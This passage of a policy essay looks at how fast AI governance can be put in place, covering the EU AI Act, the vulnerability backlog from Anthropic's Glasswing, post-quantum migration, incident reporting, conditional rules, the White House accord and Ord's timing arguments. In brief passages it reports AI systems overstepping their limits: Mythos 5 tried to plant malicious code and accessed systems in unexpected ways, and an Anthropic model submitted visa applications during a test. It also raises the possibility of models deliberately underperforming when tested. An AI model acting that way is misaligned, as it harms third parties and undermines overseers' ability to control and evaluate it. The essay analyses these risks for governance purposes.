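The law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" without fixing this. If she is right, the EU may have to reopen the law, and the seven years will prove an underestimate. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months, which is also long by the standards of AI development. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double more than four times in that period.

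More people writing standards might have prevented the postponements, but negotiators would still have needed about three years to agree on the text. Governments can act faster when they don't need a new law. The US order that led Anthropic to disable its strongest models took effect within hours, and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 has deadlines only months after its signing. Both relied on a few companies to comply, so the same approach doesn't help when millions of organisations have to change something.

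### How fast people repair software

AI can now find security flaws in software much faster than people fix them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models to find flaws in important software. The company also does its own searches of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By 2 November its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in this software (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed that 94% of those reviewed were real.

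Anthropic then has to tell the maintainers of each piece of software, who are often volunteers. A message on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from May, which can be used to compare the pace of reporting with the pace of repair.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

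Maintainers fixed 532 flaws in these 164 days, or about 3.2 a day, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. At their current rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The estimate is rough and probably too high, because many reports were recent and some don't describe real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, some because maintainers had asked for everything. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed 25 such reports, rejected 19 and judged the other six to be minor.

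Critics quote a lower number of repairs, the 217 flaws that Anthropic had marked as fixed in its public ledger. It had reported another 4,866 that were not marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger figure is a better measure of repair. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products.

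VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results a "staggering failure". Between early September and early November, the total number of findings grew by 11,813 and the number marked as fixed by 15. VulnCheck has a commercial interest, since it sells data on software flaws, but it also reports a worrying rise in findings marked as duplicates, from two to more than 1,600 in the same two months. VulnCheck infers that when a finding waits, somebody else often discovers the same flaw, and that person could be an attacker. Few attackers seem to have taken advantage so far, since VulnCheck knows of only two exploited flaws among the 442 published ones it credits to Anthropic.

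Human capacity limits how quickly software vulnerabilities found by AI can be checked and fixed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company is "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check what its models find. Some maintainers have asked for fewer reports to have time to design patches, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* says the company will try to agree with maintainers on a pace they can sustain before sending a project large numbers of reports.

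More effort would clearly help here. KIberblick runs its own small search, in which it double-checks every finding and gives maintainers evidence they can reproduce. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 projects. AI could also write the patches, but *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, found that ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 did this badly on six serious flaws. The models often blocked one way of exploiting a flaw and left others open, or changed how the program behaved. Developers have since released stronger models, so this obstacle may not last.

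A finished patch doesn't protect people until they install it. The credit-rating company Moody's found in October 2026 that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

### Replacing the world's encryption

The move to encryption that resists quantum computers shows how long a repair can take when almost every computer needs it. A large enough quantum computer could break the methods that now protect most online communication. In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to propose replacements, and in August 2024 it published the first three finished standards. A 2022 US presidential memorandum aimed to deal with most of the risk by 2035. Britain's cybersecurity agency later set the same year for completing the change, about 19 years after NIST's call for proposals.

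Hiring more people would not have let NIST finish in a year, because confidence in an encryption method comes from experts trying to break it and failing, and some attacks take years to find. No one had broken SIKE, one of the candidates, until the summer of 2022, when two researchers did so in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had chosen quickly, it might have chosen SIKE. By contrast, organisations with more staff and money can install the new methods sooner.

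In late 2026 AI made the first of these tasks faster and the second more urgent. On 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some problems in lattice cryptography, the branch of mathematics behind two of the new standards. An internal Claude model had found the attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break the standards. The group expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to keep switching to the new standards, and NIST has said it remains confident in them. If later attacks did break them, organisations that had already switched would have to switch again.

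In the same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about the encryption people use now, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026). Organisations that had waited for a clear warning would now have to rush through years of work.

Secrets that must last make the deadline earlier than it looks, because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as a simple condition. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the years needed to switch, and Z the years until someone can break the old encryption. The data is safe only if:

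X + Y ≤ Z

Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for ten years, needs nine years to switch to a new encryption method, and has 15 years until someone can break the old one. The last records it encrypts with the old method must stay secret until year 19, so they are exposed for four years. To avoid this, the hospital has to finish switching within five years, ten years before the attack becomes possible.

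### The argument that slow adoption gives society time

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden jump in what models can do doesn't cause an equally sudden change in how people live. They expect transformative effects to take decades, and think both benefits and risks come mainly from using AI rather than developing it.

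If this is right, a looser sequence becomes much safer. In the earlier scheduling example, nine years of work done in sequence missed deadlines of six and eight years. If most social effects arrive over 30 years, people would have time to finish alignment work first, watch what happens and then write rules based on experience. That would avoid much of the rework the EU faced.

They have kept to this view during 2026 but have stated its limits more clearly. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He still argued for the framework in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

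The economic evidence of 2026 mostly supports them. So does the software backlog, where the time people have for checking and repairs limits what AI can achieve. In November, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), called people's use of generative AI so normal that it was "boring".

The evidence on a possible discontinuity is less favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *At a glance*, they list an August 2026 essay, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Jaffe and Sherburn's October results on how well AI chooses experiments don't refute the essay, because choosing experiments is only part of a researcher's job. But together with the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, they make the condition in Narayanan's talk seem less unlikely.

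### Harms that don't wait for adoption

Slow adoption delays benefits more reliably than it delays harm. A hospital can't benefit from an AI system until it has bought the system, trained its staff and changed its routines. Someone who wants to attack the hospital needs only one capable model and a way in. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in their May 2026 essay, where they write that an attacker can skip "the slow process of organizational adoption". They say the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

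An AI system can sometimes attempt an attack that nobody intended, even before companies have reorganised their work around AI. During a test, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's project. A developer could also lose control of a very capable system, or use one to seize power, before customers had adopted it.

Defence depends on the slowest adopters. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have an independent 99% chance of installing a patch before an attack. On average, ten remain exposed, and the chance that all 1,000 are safe is about 1 in 23,000. Near-universal adoption would be a great success for a useful product, but it still leaves an attacker with plenty of targets.

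Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest heavily in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They suggest using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, paying experts who report flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They prefer this to restricting access to models, which they think gains only a few months because open-weight models are so close behind. They also point out that defenders have coped with a similar shock before. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, but they came to be used mainly for defence.

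That precedent is encouraging about finding flaws, but the backlog makes it less encouraging about fixing them. Resilience also has to spread through thousands of organisations, many short of money and staff. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations change slowly, this work should start well before the most dangerous capabilities arrive, without waiting for alignment to be finished.

Slow adoption of AI gives people more time to deal with the changes that depend on adoption. Workers can't lose their economic importance until companies have replaced them, so slow adoption would leave more time to prevent the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Tax systems and schools can also adjust as the effects become visible. The durations below are therefore most worrying where harm could come before society has finished adapting.

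| Case | Duration | Could more effort have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's growth from 100 million to 1.2 billion weekly users | About 3 years | Not by much, since most people could already get access |
| Productivity gains from factory electricity | Nearly 40 years | Partly, but industries had to learn by experiment |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to full effect | 7 years 3 months, as planned | Yes for the standards, less for the negotiations |
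| Clearing Anthropic's reported software flaws | Nearly 4 years at the recent rate | Yes, with more people to check reports and write patches |
| Quantum-resistant encryption, from call for proposals to completion | About 19 years, as planned | Yes for installation, less for testing the new methods |

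## Governance work alongside AI development

Negotiating laws and replacing encryption can take longer than the time many forecasters expect before very powerful AI arrives. To finish in time, people have to do some of this work while developers are still building the systems and before researchers know how to align the strongest ones. The main parts of this early governance work are gathering information, building capacity, writing rules that take effect only when AI reaches a stated capability, and making agreements between rivals. Starting early makes sense when the time saved matters more than the effort that may be lost to rework.

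### Gathering information

The simplest way to gather information is incident reporting. Developers tell the government when one of their systems does something dangerous, and officials compare the reports and warn other companies about failures that may recur. Outside testers can find failures that the developer missed or would rather not report.

In October 2026, the US government began planning a reporting system to give it early warning of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A task force called the Super Intelligence Force is responsible for the system. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force took its first action in response to an Anthropic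 model that submitted visa applications during a test. The task force has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI, and members didn't discuss any new laws at its first official meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Incident reports stay useful whatever alignment researchers discover later, so work on them is unlikely to need redoing. But companies can report only what they notice, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own incidents. Companies may also choose not to report incidents they do notice. The task force has warned that it won't tolerate late notification, and a company that expects punishment may look less hard for its own mistakes.

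Aviation regulators dealt with a similar problem in the 1970s. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. An AI company has more to gain from hiding an incident than a pilot does, so a similar system for AI companies would probably also need penalties for hiding one.

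### Building capacity

Reports are of little use to officials who can't interpret or act on them. Governments need engineers on staff, access to independent auditors, and the equipment and legal powers to stop a dangerous project. They have to build most of this before an accident, because an agency can't recruit and train a team in the week after one.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the most ambitious proposal of this kind in their 2025 research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", by which they mean the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure to restrict dangerous AI development internationally. They hope governments will eventually use it to halt work on the most advanced AI, but building the switch and using it are separate decisions. To halt a training run, governments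 would need to:

1. know who owns large numbers of AI chips and where the chips are
2. find out what the chips are doing without relying on the owner's word
3. have the legal power to order a stop
4. check that the work has ended and hasn't moved somewhere else

The US order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone shows that an intervention made without preparation can affect more people than necessary. If a way to check nationality had already been in place, Anthropic might have been able to comply without cutting off Americans too.

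People who oppose a halt today may still want governments to be able to call one later. Their main worry should be that a government could misuse this power, for example by disabling its opponents' AI while keeping its own running. Lawmakers could require a court or several countries to approve each use, though this would slow the response in an emergency.

### Rules that wait for a capability

A conditional rule specifies a capability, a test for it, and what developers must do once a model passes the test. For example, a law could require that any model able to break into well-defended networks stay off the market until its developer has protected it from theft. Developers would bear little of the cost until somebody built such a model.

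President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 works partly in this way. It lets developers give the government access to "covered" models, those most capable of hacking, up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. The order's trigger has hardly any consequence, since the review is voluntary and the government can't use it to block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. In September, policy advocates' *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework for these reviews. Outsiders can't judge whether the trigger is in the right place if they don't know what sets it off.

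How early a trigger has to go off depends on how long the response takes. METR's time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months in late 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous when their horizon reaches H, and that the response takes t months. Then the trigger can be no higher than:

H / 2^(t/3.6)

If officials need 12 months to write a rule and bring it into force, they have to start when models reach about a tenth of the dangerous level. If they have already written the rule and can apply it in one month, they can wait until models reach about 82% of that level. A low threshold covers many harmless models, so preparing the rule in advance also spares developers unnecessary restrictions.

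A model's time horizon won't match its real dangers exactly, and a model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform. Regulators therefore need several tests and a margin for error. Anthropic allowed for such uncertainty in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. It hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough for its policy to require them, but it could no longer rule this out.

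### Agreements between rivals

Rival countries can also agree on how to handle AI accidents before they agree on any limits. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, and they scheduled talks about AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). If an American AI system accidentally attacked a Chinese power grid, for instance, a quick warning might keep China from treating the attack as deliberate.

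Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the US and Chinese governments should get into the habit of talking before they need to. So far the two governments have agreed on little more than the idea of a channel for doing so. In mid-November, they still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

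An agreement to limit AI would also need a way for each side to check the other's compliance. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord gives an example from the Cold War. When the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their fleets of nuclear bombers, somebody eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord argues that people find such solutions only after thinking about a problem for a long time. Researchers can therefore usefully work on verification years before governments are willing to sign an agreement.

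The country leading in AI may see little reason to sign an agreement. When asked in September about cooperation with China, Trump said, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." His answer is roughly what Forethought's model of bargaining between rivals predicts from a confident leader, and it suggests that some of the best time for an agreement has already passed.

### The White House accord

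Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord's main commitments are for each company to put controls on its AI, hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee read the results.

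The accord did not include dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company has promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
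| Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

All of this is voluntary. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were at the lunch where the others agreed to it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

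The deadlines are also in a slightly odd order, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. If each company writes its own standards, it can make the audit easier by setting them low.

The arrangement resembles the way American companies have their accounts audited. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress then created a public body to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audited. The accord has no such oversight of the auditors, though it allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law over time.

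The accord shows some advantages of making rules after the systems exist. It came together very quickly. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before the signing. The accord also addresses a failure that people have seen, since Mythos 5 had accessed systems in unexpected ways in July. The controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

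But the accord was quick partly because it required little. The companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. By September they had products in wide use and the government was relying on their consent, so the head of one company could write the first draft. Even on this schedule, the last deadline is 124 days after the signing, slightly longer than the time horizon was taking to double.

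The weak terms may reflect the administration's views on regulation as well as the timing. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An administration that favoured regulation might have demanded more on the same day.

The European Union's AI Act took years to negotiate, but companies can't opt out of it. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer has to test such a model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code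 on how to comply, which Microsoft and Amazon signed, but Meta still has to obey the Act.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The accord and the AI Act illustrate a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its effects to foresee the need. By the time they know the effects, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

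Leaded petrol was one of Collingridge's examples. Fuel companies began selling it in 1923 because it made engines run better, and carmakers then designed engines that depended on it. Removing the lead later meant changing both refineries and cars. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021.

Some doctors had warned about the lead as early as the 1920s, so ignorance explains only part of the delay. While control is still easy, people may also lack the will to act on what they know. AI seems to combine both halves of the dilemma, because nobody knows how superintelligence would behave and the companies trying to build it are already rich and influential.

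Collingridge didn't conclude that governments should simply regulate early. He recommended decisions whose mistakes people can detect quickly and correct cheaply.

### The case against starting early

Early rules can cover too much or too little. In 1865, Parliament required somebody to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on British roads, at first with a red flag, and limited the vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Lawmakers were thinking of heavy steam engines, but the law later applied to light motor cars too. Parliament did not relax it for them until 1896, so the British public lost some of the early benefits of cars. The AI Act's threshold could cover too little, because developers may learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁵ training calculations.

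Regulation can also entrench the largest companies, because they can most easily afford to comply. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites when the EU began enforcing its data protection law in 2018. Within a week, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of this effect had disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. Hiring an auditor is a small expense for a company like Google but might be a serious one for a new competitor. A law based on the accord could therefore protect the companies that wrote the accord, unless small developers were exempt.

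Governance work can also slow alignment research, because governments and alignment teams want to hire many of the same scarce experts. Suppose alignment would take the current researchers four years, the work can be divided freely among them, and a tenth of them leave to become regulators. The rest would then need 4 / 0.9 ≈ 4.4 years, a delay of about five months. The delay could be longer if the people who left were the few who could lead theoretical research.

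But some of those people would still help with alignment. Government researchers at UK AISI, for instance, ran the replays of the Mythos 5 attack. Some of the expertise used for outside testing can therefore also benefit alignment, which probably isn't true of expertise used to fill in compliance forms.

### Making early rules easier to correct

People who favour an early start can answer many of these objections by separating preparation from enforcement. Suppose that a rule would cost society 10 units and prevent 30 units of harm if a certain danger arrives soon, which has a 25% chance of happening. Suppose also that anyone who starts only when the danger appears will be too late. Then:

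- enacting the rule now is worth 0.25 × 30 − 10 = −2.5
- doing nothing is worth 0
- preparing the rule for 1 unit, and paying the other 9 only if a trigger goes off, is worth 0.25 × 30 − (1 + 0.25 × 9) = 4.25

In this example, somebody who rejects the rule today should still want officials to prepare it. The calculation assumes that the trigger always detects the danger and never raises a false alarm. If it missed the danger half the time, preparation would be worth only about 1.6, and false alarms would reduce this further.

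Lawmakers can also give a rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they renew it. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons ended this way in 2004, after ten years. But expiry dates don't guarantee a rethink. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date is also a poor choice for a safeguard that society may suddenly need, because opponents can end the safeguard just by blocking the vote to renew it.

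Governments can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong target by starting with work that would be useful under many outcomes. Officials who understand AI could help regulate a dangerous model, negotiate a treaty or explain why a proposed law is unnecessary. A detailed technical standard is useful only if its authors guessed correctly about the systems it would cover.

### When each kind of work is worth most

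Toby Ord considered this choice more generally in a 2014 essay. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, compares an hour of work now with an hour of the same work later, and identifies one reason to wait and four reasons to start:

- **Nearsightedness** favours waiting. People see distant problems less clearly, so they may work on the wrong risk or on something that others would have solved anyway.
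- **Course setting** means finding out whether the whole effort is heading in the right direction. A correction is worth more the earlier it comes.
- **Self-improvement** means gaining lasting skills or influence, which people can use for longer if they gain them early.
- **Growth** means using work now to get more work done later, for example by recruiting people who then recruit others.
- **Serial depth** means that some projects have many stages that people must complete in order.

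Ord thought most of the risk from AI was then 25 to 35 years away. At that distance, research on specific risks could easily be less than a tenth as valuable as it would be later, while work on growth or direction could be ten times as valuable. Ord therefore recommended spending the following decade mostly on growth or direction and leaving most research on particular risks until afterwards. Ord was least sure about serial depth, since examples from business suggested that people needed to start only a couple of years ahead, far less than the 25 years in Soares's toy model.

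The decade is now over, and a shorter timeline changes the balance between recruiting and work on specific problems. Ord suggested that an early hour of recruiting could produce a hundred extra hours later. If a movement grows by 25% a year, that return takes about 21 years, and in three years the hour would not quite double. Nearsightedness also matters less, because people can study real incidents instead of guessing about them. By Ord's reasoning, much more governance work should now address specific problems.

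The Effective Altruism Forum featured the essay again in 2026, 12 years after it was crossposted there from the Global Priorities Project. One commenter thought the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for such large problems, and had repeatedly diverted resources from growth. If so, people didn't fully follow the essay's advice, and there is now less time for growth to help.

### Planning for short and long timelines

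This reasoning depends on how much time is left, which nobody knows. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay, that most people should therefore plan for a wide range of arrival dates for transformative AI. Ord loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord's median date is 2038, with an 80% chance of arrival between three and 100 years after the essay was written.

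Ord gives two reasons for such a wide range. Well-informed experts disagree, and it would be arrogant to assume that most of them are wrong. Many individual experts are also very uncertain. Ord quotes a forecast by Kokotajlo that gave a 28% chance that AI would match top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. On those figures, there was a 72% chance that such AI would arrive under a later president, who might care little about an accord that is only morally binding. Kokotajlo's forecasts for related milestones have since moved earlier.

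Ord warns policymakers against picking whichever credible date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because an eruption is unlikely. The mayor also can't wait for certainty, which may come too late for anything but a hasty reaction. Because the world is least prepared for an early arrival, Ord wants governments to give short timelines more weight than their probability alone would justify.

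Slow projects can still be worthwhile. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its value. If the chance is instead 60%, the project keeps only 40% of its value and must be more than 2.5 times as valuable as a quick one to be the better choice. Founding a research field or training a generation of experts could be that valuable, because the benefits can multiply for years.

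No one person has to prepare for every possible AI timeline. One group can set up an emergency channel while another trains students who may not hold senior posts for a decade. Ord thinks that the world as a whole does too little about short timelines, but that specialists in AI risk may do too little about long ones.

### What to begin now

The table applies both of Ord's arguments to particular governance tasks.

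| Task | When | Reason from the 2014 essay | Value across timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and outside testing | Begin now | Course setting: reports show which problems are real | Useful within months and for as long as people build AI |
| Training government experts and auditors | Begin now | Self-improvement and growth: early staff can train others | Some help soon, much more after several years |
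| A US–China incident channel | Begin now | Serial depth: the two sides need time to agree on procedures and practise them | A cheap hedge against an early crisis |
| The means to halt development | Build now, hold the power in reserve | Serial depth: verification has to work before a halt can | Most valuable on short timelines, but hard to finish in time |
| Limits on releasing dangerous models | Prepare and hold | Nearsightedness: the right limits depend on what the models can do | A trigger lets the rule arrive when the capability does |
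| Income support for mass job losses | Prepare and hold | Nearsightedness: nobody knows how many people will need it | Officials can expand a tested payment system early or late |
| A detailed safety standard for superintelligence | Wait | Nearsightedness: researchers don't yet know how to test for safety | Early drafts would probably need rewriting |

Some of these tasks will change category as people learn more. For instance, officials should start on the detailed standard once alignment researchers agree on what to measure, even if the rest of alignment remains unsolved. If AI is about to reach a dangerous level before researchers agree, a flawed standard may be better than none, or governments may have to use their power to halt AI development.
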